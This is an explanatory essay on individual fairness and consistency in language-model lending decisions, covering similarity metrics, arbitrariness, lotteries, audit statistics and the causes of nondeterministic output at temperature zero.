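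A language model at temperature zero also applies an implicit cutoff. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "decline", it approves whenever the probability of "approve" is above 0.50. Suppose Ana's probability is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49. Sampling from these probabilities would give them nearly equal chances of approval. At temperature zero, Ana is approved on every run and Ben is declined on every run, so a difference of 0.02 in approval probability becomes a difference of 1.

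Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing random decisions. The lender could refuse everyone below 600, approve everyone above 700 and let the chance of approval rise steadily in between. Applicants with scores of 649 and 651 would then have chances of 0.49 and 0.51, which satisfies the condition exactly. But if the lender drew separately for each applicant, two people who both score 649 would get opposite answers about half the time, whereas a fixed cutoff would always give them the same answer. Using one draw for everyone would fix that but bring back the swings in volume. Wu and colleagues prove that some unfairness always remains when the lender picks at random from a limited number of fixed rules. With ten equally likely cutoffs, for example, two people on either side of a cutoff could still differ by 0.1 in their chances of approval.

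One response is that the condition is too strict. Fleisher mentions work by Johnson and Jordan, who formalised the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment and found that it would rule out a minimum driving age. Few people think a driving age is unfair to someone one day too young. A clear line lets people predict the result and check it afterwards, and a lender might reasonably accept some unfairness near the line in exchange. That defence is much weaker in the case of Ana and Ben. A borrower can find out that the cutoff is 650, but Ben has no way of knowing that leaving out "I was" will put him on the wrong side of a line.

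A human reviewer does not necessarily widen the gap. Dwork and colleagues show that if a system satisfies the condition, any further step that uses only its outcome also satisfies it, even if that step is random. If a loan officer sees only "approve" or "decline" and overturns a fixed share of each, Ana's and Ben's final chances of approval differ by no more than they did before the review. The guarantee no longer holds if the officer also reads their letters, because the officer may respond to the writing.

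### Who decides which applicants are alike

Ana and Ben are an easy case because they have the same facts. For most pairs, somebody has to decide how much each difference should count. Dwork and colleagues say the metric should ideally reflect how similar people truly are or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They don't want to rely on the firm for the metric because their framework assumes the firm cannot be trusted.

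They point to credit scores as a metric that lenders already use, and *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) adds insurance risk scores. The same-class rule in US insurance law is also a rough metric, since it sets the distance between two customers in the same risk class to zero. It gives much less guidance on how differently an insurer may treat people in neighbouring classes. ECOA provides even less of a metric, since it only rules out certain differences.

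Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, repeats an old criticism that the principle of treating like cases alike is "empty" until someone says which similarities count. Choosing them often involves a judgement about justice. In one of his examples, two applicants have the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. A college might decide that this applicant is more qualified, because the same score took more ability or effort. A college that disagreed would treat the two as equally qualified. Both colleges could apply the Dwork condition correctly and reach different conclusions.

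Fleisher makes a similar point with two colleges. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who are more likely to succeed there because the college and the job market are hostile to Black students. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each college, there is a metric under which it satisfies the condition. Most people would see a moral difference between the two, but they have to make that judgement before they can choose a metric. Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always capture similarity, because some moral values may have no common scale.

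If experts can't write down a metric, software might learn one from their judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a human arbiter to compare people and then extending the answers to new cases. The method assumes the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases. Fleisher objects that implicit biases would remain. Adding arbiters helps if their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel out, but not if most of them make the same mistake, such as assuming that someone who writes like Ben is careless with money. The metric would then put Ana and Ben far apart, and the condition would permit the difference in treatment it was supposed to prevent.

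Borrowing a metric from another field carries a similar risk. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a project identifying similar heart patients could help health insurers treat similar people alike. Fleisher replies that metrics developed for other purposes often won't suit fairness. For example, two patients might need the same treatment, but an insurer can't tell from that alone whether it should charge them the same price.

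A firm that controls the metric can make almost any system look fair. In the extreme case, a lender could define the distance between two applicants as the difference between the approval chances its own model gives them. The condition would then hold whatever the model did. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that manipulation is possible when a system predicts scores, and argues that the condition is very weak for some choices of features and metric. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people "essentially contested", meaning that people can reasonably understand it in different ways.

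A lender could compare two applications by using a language model to convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measuring the distance between the lists. This requires no arbiter and works for any pair of files, but the distance reflects the whole text, including its style, and may change little when an important fact changes. Suppose a third applicant, Carla, copies Ana's sentence but says that she missed nine payments instead of one. Carla is a much worse risk than Ana, but their texts share almost every word. Ben has the same facts as Ana, but his text shares far fewer words with hers. An embedding could easily place Carla's text closer to Ana's than Ben's is. A lender using that distance as its metric would have to give Ana and Carla similar chances, and could treat Ben differently because of how he writes.

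Comparing the facts themselves, such as income, rent and the number of missed payments, makes more sense. Someone still has to list the relevant facts and decide how much each one matters, and if a language model extracts them, it may make mistakes. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building pairs that should be at distance zero, as Priest did by rewriting complaints with instructions to keep every fact. Even then, people and models can disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. When Priest asked two language models to check the rewrites, one flagged important factual changes in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

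### Whether a random refusal wrongs anyone

Suppose everyone agrees that Ana and Ben are alike, both have a 0.70 chance of approval, and Ben loses the draw. He has been unlucky, but it is less clear that the lender has wronged him. In a 2022 paper that many later writers discuss, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one, and that the moral problem appears when the same arbitrary rule operates across a whole market. Their argument has roughly these steps:

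1. A lender's decision is arbitrary, in the most plausible sense, if the way the lender makes it does not serve the lender's own goals, such as making profitable loans.
2. Lenders have duties to applicants, but these do not include a general duty to pursue their own profits efficiently.
3. So one arbitrary refusal does not wrong an applicant, unless it also breaks some other duty, such as a promise to use certain criteria or a ban on considering race.
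4. If many lenders use the same system, or systems trained on similar data, they will tend to refuse the same people.
5. Being shut out of most loans or jobs does serious harm to a person's life, so it needs a justification.
6. An arbitrary rule has no such justification, because it doesn't even serve the lender's goals.

They conclude that the wrong is the widespread exclusion. Even a rule that serves lenders' goals may lack a good enough justification if it shuts someone out almost everywhere.

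Ben might reply that he wants the lender to treat him like Ana, and that his complaint has nothing to do with the lender's profits. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only relative to some purpose. Ana and Ben are alike because they are equally likely to repay, so a lender that approves one and refuses the other has made a mistake by its own standards. In their view, Ben is therefore still complaining that the lender is inefficient.

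This is the weakest part of the argument. Ben is complaining about how he was treated compared with Ana, and that is not obviously just a complaint about efficiency. Fleisher notes that, on many accounts of fairness, a decision maker must be able to justify a person's treatment to that person. A lender can explain the refusal by telling Ben that he lost a random draw, but he may still ask why there was a draw at all. US insurance law supports his complaint more firmly than moral theory does, because the same-class rule creates the kind of separate duty that Creel and Hellman treat as an exception. Their conclusion about isolated decisions fits ordinary US lending better than it fits insurance.

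If they are right about exclusion, making a language model more consistent could sometimes leave Ben worse off. Suppose five lenders use the same model, and it gives Ben a 0.45 probability of approval. If all five run it at temperature zero, all five refuse him, and taking the majority answer from many runs would tend to produce the same result. If each lender instead samples once, independently, he has a 95% chance of at least one approval. But the same randomness would give an applicant who probably can't repay, and has a 0.10 probability of approval, a 41% chance of getting at least one loan.

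On this view, a consistent response to Ben's writing style is more worrying than random variation between runs, because he faces the same disadvantage at every lender that uses the model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) formalizes this pattern, in which the same individuals or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision maker.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms cause more exclusion. They focus on hiring and assume a fixed number of jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one will miss out whether the employers use the same algorithm or different ones, though the choice of algorithms affects who it is. When every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because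 the results depend on one ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the result changes if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. Using different algorithms then gives each applicant more ways to succeed, and more people succeed overall. They think this is unrealistic for hiring, because it assumes that using different algorithms creates jobs. Consumer lending is arguably closer to the fixed-score case. A lender's funds are limited, but approving Ana for $12,000 rarely means refusing Ben. So their reply is less convincing for loans than for jobs, although some of the extra loans would go to people who default.

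### Lotteries and decisions about risk

Some philosophers think that fairness can require a random choice. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on an argument by the philosopher John Broome. In this argument, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires giving it to them. Two patients who are equal in every relevant way, including how long they have waited, have equal claims to a kidney. If only one kidney is available and the hospital simply picks one patient, it overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each of them a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

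Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to deserve no chance. He therefore recommends a weighted lottery. If two patients need the same kidney and their claims have strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, their chances would be 51% and 49%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to using a weighted lottery when one claim is much stronger than the other. Suppose one person will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. If the second person wins the lottery, the result seems deeply unfair to the first.

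Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cutoff. Half of the places go to those with the strongest claims, and a weighted lottery distributes the rest among the next group. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, using a model that predicted who would still be out of work after a year and an imagined programme with places for a quarter of the people. Randomising half of the places reduced the programme's success at reaching the long-term unemployed by only 0.8%, compared with always choosing the people with the highest predicted risk. The loss was small partly because the predictions were not very accurate. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of the people chosen turned out to be long-term unemployed.

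A lottery is harder to justify for Ana and Ben's loans. A kidney programme compares patients because it can't help all of them, but a lender mainly asks whether each applicant is likely to repay, and the answer for Ben doesn't depend on Ana. If both are good risks, the lender can approve both, and refusing Ben at random doesn't satisfy anyone else's claim. Jain and colleagues accept a similar limit for criminal trials, where the court must judge each defendant separately and a random verdict would be unfair. A subsidised loan fund with money for 100 borrowers and 300 equally deserving applicants would be a better candidate for a lottery.

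The case for a random draw is even weaker for insurance prices. Nothing is scarce and a price can take almost any value, so two customers with the same expected cost can pay the same premium, with no need to draw lots for a lower one.

Supporters of lotteries can reply that lenders don't know for sure who will repay. Jain and colleagues argue that a fixed decision overstates how certain a prediction is, and that people whom the available data describe poorly may repeatedly suffer the same error. This is a reasonable concern near a cutoff, where a lender has little basis for separating a 649 from a 651. But uncertainty doesn't require a random refusal. The lender could ask both Ben and Ana for more documents, offer both a smaller loan or charge both an interest rate that reflects the uncertainty.

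Applicants may also dislike random decisions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that many scholars favour deliberate randomness when everyone making the same decision is a bigger concern than arbitrariness in individual cases. But it also cites 2024 research that found the people affected were strongly averse to any randomness in automated decisions. Their dislike doesn't make lotteries unfair, but a lender that used one would have to explain it to rejected applicants.

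Even where a lottery is justified, a language model's accidental randomness is a poor substitute for one. Jain and colleagues make the same point about human inconsistency. Judges often disagree about the same case, but these disagreements don't give people chances that match the strength of their claims, and social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. A model that gives Ana a 0.62 chance and Ben a 0.55 chance because of their prose has the same flaw, since their claims are equal and a fair lottery would give them equal chances.

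## How consistency is measured

A lender often can't look up the chances of approval that its system gives two similar applicants, so it has to estimate them by running applications through the system more than once and comparing the results. Measures of consistency differ in what they compare, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Disagreement rates and score differences

The disagreement rate is the probability that two runs, or two versions of the same file, receive different decisions. If the lender runs Ben's file B times and gets B₁ approvals and B₀ refusals, the estimate for his file is

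2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B(B − 1))

One measure of inconsistency is the share of pairs of runs on the same file that disagree. If ten runs produce seven approvals and three refusals, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or about 47%. Averaging this share over many files gives a rate for the whole system.

A low disagreement rate is weaker evidence of consistency when one outcome is rare, because even random decisions would usually agree. In the complaints experiment by Priest, two versions of a complaint would have received different decisions about 16% of the time if GPT-4o-mini had awarded money at random to the same share of versions. The actual rate was 3.8%, about a quarter of that. Disagreement is also more likely to appear when more versions are compared, and 14.6% of complaints had at least one differing decision among their 36 versions.

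A lender could compare how often Ana's and Ben's files get different decisions with how often repeated runs of each file do, but this comparison can easily miss a small difference in their chances of approval. Suppose Ana has a 0.62 chance of approval and Ben has a 0.55 chance. Two runs of Ana's file disagree 47.1% of the time, two runs of Ben's disagree 49.5% of the time, and a run of Ana's disagrees with a run of Ben's 48.8% of the time. In general, if two files have approval chances p and q, the disagreement rate between them exceeds the average of their own repeat rates by (p − q)². Here that is only 0.005, or half a percentage point, even though Ben's chance of approval is seven points lower.

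If the system returns scores, the lender can use the mean absolute pairwise difference. For m versions of a file with scores s₁ to sₘ, it is

(2 / (m(m − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} |s_i − s_j|

Suppose four wordings of Ben's file get approval probabilities of 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.70. The average gap between pairs is 0.08. With a cutoff of 0.50, all four wordings lead to approval. With a cutoff of 0.60, only two do, so four of the six pairs get different decisions. The average gap is the same at both cutoffs, so it doesn't show how often rewording the file would change the decision.

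Scores pick up differences that labels hide, as Jev's payment probabilities did. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly links both "his" and "her" to a nurse in otherwise identical sentences, but is much less confident about "his".

### Comparing people with their neighbours

A lender that has only one past decision per applicant can compare each person with similar people. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a consistency score that does this. For each applicant, it finds the k nearest neighbours, meaning the k people with the most similar recorded facts, and compares the applicant's decision with theirs. The open-source toolkit AIF360 uses five neighbours by default and calculates

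1 − (1/n) Σ_i | y_i − (1/k) Σ_{j∈N(i)} y_j |

where y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, n is the number of applicants and N(i) is the set of applicant i's neighbours. If the lender declines Ben but approves four of his five neighbours, Ben adds 0.8 to the outer sum. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as their neighbours.

The formula printed in 2013 compared each decision with the neighbours' total instead of their average. With five neighbours, a lender that approved everyone would have scored 0.2 instead of 1. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) corrected this error, which they called a minor bug, in *iFair*, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

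Averaging can hide unequal treatment when the outputs are probabilities. If Ben's probability is 0.5, and two of his four neighbours have 0.9 and the other two have 0.1, he matches the local average but differs from each neighbour by 0.4. Zhao and Ng (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that if every close pair satisfies a limit like the Dwork condition, each person must also be close to the local average. The reverse isn't true, because the differences can cancel. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) cites earlier work by Waller and colleagues that raises the same concern, and notes that the result is sensitive to the choice of similarity metric.

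Zhao and Ng point out that Ben's result can also change when the comparison group changes, even if his own prediction stays the same. Their version of the measure compares each person only with others within a set distance, so an applicant with nobody that close automatically gets a perfect result. Using a fixed number of neighbours avoids this, but the lender may then compare an unusual applicant with people who aren't much like them.

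Rare approvals also inflate this score. A lender that approved 5% of applicants at random, ignoring every fact in their files, would still score about 0.905 on average.

### Agreement between retrained models

Ben might also ask whether he would have got the same answer if the developer had trained the model on slightly different data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this for conventional prediction models. They resampled the training data, typically trained 101 models, and calculated each person's self-consistency:

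1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B₀ and B₁ count the models that predict each outcome. Self-consistency is one minus the disagreement rate, calculated across models instead of runs. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree.

On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their prediction depended on which model was used, even though average error rates differed little between racial groups. Arbitrariness can also differ between groups. On a dataset about income, the models disagreed more about men than about women. In 2017 mortgage data from New York, the difference in disagreement between Hispanic and other applicants was smaller.

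A lender that rents a language model can't retrain it 101 times. It can apply the same formula to repeated runs of the one model, but the result measures variation between runs. A deterministic system would score 1 on that test even if a small change in its training data would have reversed Ben's decision. Self-consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, as Cooper and colleagues note, so all 101 models can agree on a wrong decision.

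### Separating facts, wording and chance

A system's decisions should vary when applicants' facts vary, but the measures above don't show how much of the variation comes from those facts. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans divide the variation into shares due to intent, articulation and a residual. Intent is what a person means to convey, which in their loan tests is the applicant's profile. Articulation is how the text expresses that intent. The residual is the variation that remains when the model processes the same text again.

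Let v be the output, F the facts and W the wording. With v scaled so that its total variance is 1, the shares are

intent = Var_F(E[v | F])

articulation = E_F[Var_W(E[v | F, W])]

residual = E_{F,W}[Var(v | F, W)]

where E means an average and Var a variance. The three shares add up to 1.

Suppose a lender tests two sets of facts in two wordings and finds these chances of approval:

| | Formal wording | Casual wording |
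|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Nine missed payments | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The averages for the two sets of facts are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a variance of 0.09, so the intent share is 36%. Within each row, the wording shifts the chance of approval 0.1 above or below the row's average, which gives a variance of 0.01 and an articulation share of 4%. The remaining 0.15 comes from random variation between runs, so the residual share is 60%.

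Categories such as "approve", "refer" and "decline" have no natural numerical scale, so for these Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(v) = MI(F; v) + MI(W; v | F) + H(v | F, W)

H is entropy and MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing each term by H(v) gives the shares, which are 27.8%, 4.7% and 67.5% for the table above. Results from the two methods therefore aren't interchangeable.

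The shares also depend on which applicants the lender tests. If the second applicant had missed two payments instead of nine, and had a 0.80 chance of approval, or 0.60 with casual wording, the variance shares would be about 1% for the facts and 5% for the wording. Casual wording would still lower each applicant's chance by 20 percentage points. A lender could reduce its wording share just by choosing applicants who differ more.

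Kunievsky and Evans used back-translation to produce different wordings with the same meaning. GPT-4.1 translated a text through a chain of dissimilar languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers selected a varied set of the results. For their loan tests, an approval task and a five-point risk rating, they combined 12 applicant profiles with 10 phrasings and collected 25 answers to each combination.

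For the two smallest Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, much of the variation was residual, meaning that the models often changed their answer to the same text. The profile mattered much more for the larger models. The researchers sampled at temperature 1. Their other tests showed that lower temperatures reduce the residual share, so part of it comes from a setting that a lender could change.

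In the loan tests, the researchers rephrased the bank's instructions, which would normally be the same for every applicant, and left the applicant profiles unchanged. The tests therefore don't show how Ben's writing would affect the lender's decision. To measure that, the lender would have to rephrase his explanation and keep the instructions fixed.

### Why a system that declines everyone scores perfectly

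A lender that declines every applicant has a disagreement rate of zero, no differences between scores, a neighbour consistency of 1 and a self-consistency of 1. Fleisher describes a similar college system that rejects everyone. The three-way split does show that the facts make no difference to the lender's decisions, because Kunievsky and Evans set all the shares, including the intent share, to zero when the output never varies.

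Less extreme systems can also look better than they are. Kunievsky and Evans calculate the intent share as a fraction of intent and articulation combined. In their main experiment, on everyday estimation questions, the smallest models did better on this ratio than the larger ones. The smallest models were relatively insensitive to phrasing, but they also responded weakly to the content of the question.

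An audit should therefore test fact sensitivity alongside consistency. Priest did this by strengthening some complaints with a documented bank error and weakening others by making the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the strengthened versions. A system that responds to changes this large could still miss subtler ones, so a lender should also try small edits, such as two missed payments instead of one. It should also vary several facts, since a system whose decisions depended only on missed payments would pass a test that changed nothing else.

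### Designing an audit

The lender first has to choose which files to test. Suppose 10% of applicants are near the cutoff and their files get conflicting decisions 20% of the time, while the other 90% get them 1% of the time. The overall rate is 2.9%. An audit of only typical files would find a rate of about 1%, and an audit that drew equally from both groups without reweighting would find 10.5%. The most useful report gives both groups' rates and the weighted total. If the lender uses trial runs to find borderline files, it should leave those runs out of the results, because counting the conflicts used to select the files would make the system look less stable than it is.

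Each file then goes through the same set of tests. For Ben's loan application they could be:

| Test | Change to the file | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | None | Same decision |
| Paraphrase | "I missed one card payment while in hospital for three weeks in March 2025, and paid it the next month." | Same decision |
| Reorder | Rent appears before income | Same decision |
| Material fact | Nine missed payments instead of one | Lower chance of approval |

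The identical repeats provide a baseline. If 3% of decisions change when the text stays the same, a 3% rate for paraphrases is no evidence that wording matters. The lender should mix the tests and run them over the same period, so that a vendor's update doesn't look like an effect of wording. Priest took this precaution when he repeated his comparison of original and standardised complaints on a single day.

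Paraphrases should come from more than one source, because each writer or model rephrases text differently. About half of the variation in Jev's payment probability for a given complaint was due to which of two models had rewritten it. Tests should vary the order of the permitted answers as well as the order of the facts. Three possible outcomes can be listed in six orders.

Checking that the paraphrases kept the facts is essential when disagreement is rare. If 5% of a lender's paraphrases changed a fact and 4% of its decisions disagreed, the altered facts could in principle explain all the disagreement. Two people who read 200 of Kunievsky and Evans's paraphrases accepted 95% and 91% of them. The checkers should not see the decisions, and the lender can test them by planting edits it knows are material. Priest required his two checking models to catch at least 80% of such edits, and both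 caught at least 98%, though they often disagreed about ordinary rewrites. The lender should then recalculate the disagreement rate using only the paraphrases that passed.

### How many repeats are enough

Suppose the lender picks 300 files at random, runs each one twice and finds no disagreements. The true rate might still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate r that solves

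(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of independent pairs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no disagreements. For a lender with 50,000 applicants, a 1% rate would mean 500 people whose decision changes on a second run.

The pairs have to be independent. Running Ben's file 25 times also produces 300 pairs, but they come from only 25 answers. If all 25 were approvals, his chance of refusal could still be as high as 11%, and two runs would then disagree 20% of the time. Ten paraphrases of each of 30 files aren't 300 independent tests either, because versions of one file tend to get similar decisions. Priest allowed for this by resampling whole complaints when he calculated his margins of error.

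### When changes cancel out

A paired audit compares decisions on files that are identical except for one detail. Suppose a lender takes 1,000 files, replaces a name common in one ethnic group with a name common in another, and finds that 50 decisions change. With the second group's name, 27 approvals become refusals and 23 refusals become approvals. The second group's approval rate is therefore lower by 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

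McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction. It uses only the pairs that disagree, since the other 950 contain no information about direction. If the name had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (27 − 23)² / 50 = 0.32

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 3.84, so a split of 27 to 23 could easily arise by chance. Reaching the threshold would take a split of about 32 to 18. The test does not show that the system treats the groups equally, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.0 point in the second group's favour to 1.8 points against it.

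The swap changed the decision in 5% of the files, whatever the average gap. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for 16 language models sentencing defendants in Chinese criminal cases. It defines inconsistency as the share of cases in which the sentence changes when one detail, such as the defendant's sex, is edited, and bias as a systematic shift in one direction. Models with more inconsistency tended to show less bias, so choosing a model on bias alone could mean choosing a less consistent one.

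To interpret its 50 changed decisions, the lender still needs to know how many decisions change when it runs the original files twice. If 48 out of 1,000 change, the name swap adds almost nothing to the system's ordinary instability. If only 5 change, the swap adds about 45, and the system would be responding to the edit in ways that help some applicants and hurt others, even though the average gap is only 0.4 points.

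## Different answers to the same file on different runs

If a lender submits Ben's file twice and gets an approval and a refusal, the simplest explanation is sampling. The software makes its random draws with a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. Reusing the seed reproduces the draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't prevent small changes in the probabilities themselves.

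A lender that rents a model may not control the sampling either. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, and that Anthropic has never let customers choose a seed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on lending, hiring and medical triage at temperature zero, but two of the services added sampling that the researchers could not turn off. The study's margins of error do not include variation between runs.

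### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A model often produces different text from the same file on different runs, even at temperature zero. That setting removes the random draw, so the text can change only if the probabilities change. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight common tasks, using settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

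The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such additions to produce each token's score.

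Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the main cause of these differences is the changing number of requests a server processes together. A common explanation had been that a chip's many processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but for a given workload they normally add the numbers in the same order every time. The workload changes because the server handles requests from many customers in a batch, which grows and shrinks with demand. Each core can calculate a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds the subtotals. The last digits of Ben's score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

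Prefix caching can have a similar effect. Providers often use it to store the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a lender's prompt template, so that they don't have to process it again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that prefix caching changes how many of a request's tokens the model processes at once, which can again change the order of the additions. Ben's file might get slightly different scores depending on whether the server still has the template stored.

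*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that these differences are tiny and change the chosen token only when the top two scores are very close. If the model outputs only one word, and Ana's probabilities are 0.62 for "approve" and 0.38 for "decline", rounding will not change her result. It could change the result for someone whose two probabilities are almost exactly equal.

### How small differences grow

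Many large models use a mixture of experts. A part of the model called the router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, the experts, instead of using the whole model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this routing can vary with server load and tiny numerical differences. If the router gives two experts almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. This can change the model's calculations by much more than the original rounding difference.

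Rounding differences are also more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing between two runs, a one-token answer would change about once in 1,000 repeats, but a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere. After the first change, the model generates each later token from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this problem especially pronounced in models that reason before they answer, where small early rounding differences can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the number or type of chips could also change the output.

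In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference changed only the wording.

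### What identical output costs

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call this batch-invariant inference, where inference means running a trained model. With the new software, all 1,000 texts were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the result also suggests that changes in routing do not need a separate fix, at least in that setup.

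The new software was slower. A test of 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore reduced throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives this loss as 61.5%, which is actually the increase in running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

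Other developers have reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the method. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts SGLang's slowdown at about 34%. However, *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's developers measured speed with prefix caching turned off. A lender that relies on caching therefore can't assume that its slowdown would be the same.

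On a shared server, one customer's need for identical output can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which required identical output. The server had to use the slower method for the whole batch, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why firms use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. It proposes generating all text at normal speed, then checking and redoing it only for the requests that need identical output.

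### Changes by the provider

Batch-invariant software gives Ben the same answer tomorrow only if the provider still runs the same model in the same way. A provider can change the chips or the software without changing the model's name. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites research in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

Software faults can also make a model's answers differ between runs. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, describe a problem that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an error in compiling its sampling code caused random anomalies at certain batch sizes. A lender testing one file at a time might have missed such a fault, because the batch sizes in its tests could differ from those in normal use.

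New releases of a model can also change its decisions. Han wrote 32 financial cases, covering credit, trading, money laundering alerts and investment portfolios, and ran each one three times on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The most common decision for each case was the same in the first two releases. The third and fourth releases each differed from the first in three cases, but not the same three. Every change was towards a more cautious decision, such as holding an investment instead of buying it. With so few cases, this is weak evidence about how often decisions change, but it shows that the number of changed decisions can stay the same between releases while the cases affected differ.

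To detect an unannounced change to the model, a lender can save a set of files and rerun them at intervals. It also needs same-day repeats as a baseline. Priest found that Jev's probabilities differed by an average of 0.020 between his original scores and a later run, close to the 0.021 he found when he simply scored texts twice, so he had no sign that the model had changed.

### How often the text changes and how often the decision does

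A model can look much more or less repeatable depending on whether a study compares its texts or its decisions. Khatchadourian and Franco compared texts, running financial tasks 16 times at temperature zero and counting two outputs as the same only if they matched exactly. Two small models, IBM's Granite 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, gave identical output every time, but the outputs of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B matched only 12.5% of the time.

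They conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work, but the evidence is weak. They tested five models and didn't run them all on the same system, so model size may not explain the difference. With only 16 runs, GPT-OSS-120B has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 3.5% to 36%. Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite. More importantly for Ben, the models answered questions about company filings, drafted client messages and wrote database queries, but didn't approve or reject anyone. A model could word its reasons for approving him differently on every run and still approve him every time.

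Han ran each of the 32 financial cases five times on a small Llama model, with different seeds and no temperature setting. No case produced the same text in all five runs, but 19 got the same decision every time. Two runs of the same case reached different decisions about 17% of the time.

Han also tested 32 real applications for home equity credit. The same Llama model gave an application its most common decision in 86% of runs. When he split the work between ten AI agents, each building on reports from others, that figure fell to 62%. At temperature zero, runs that used a single call to the model produced identical text and decisions every time, but the model approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom a conventional credit model had refused.

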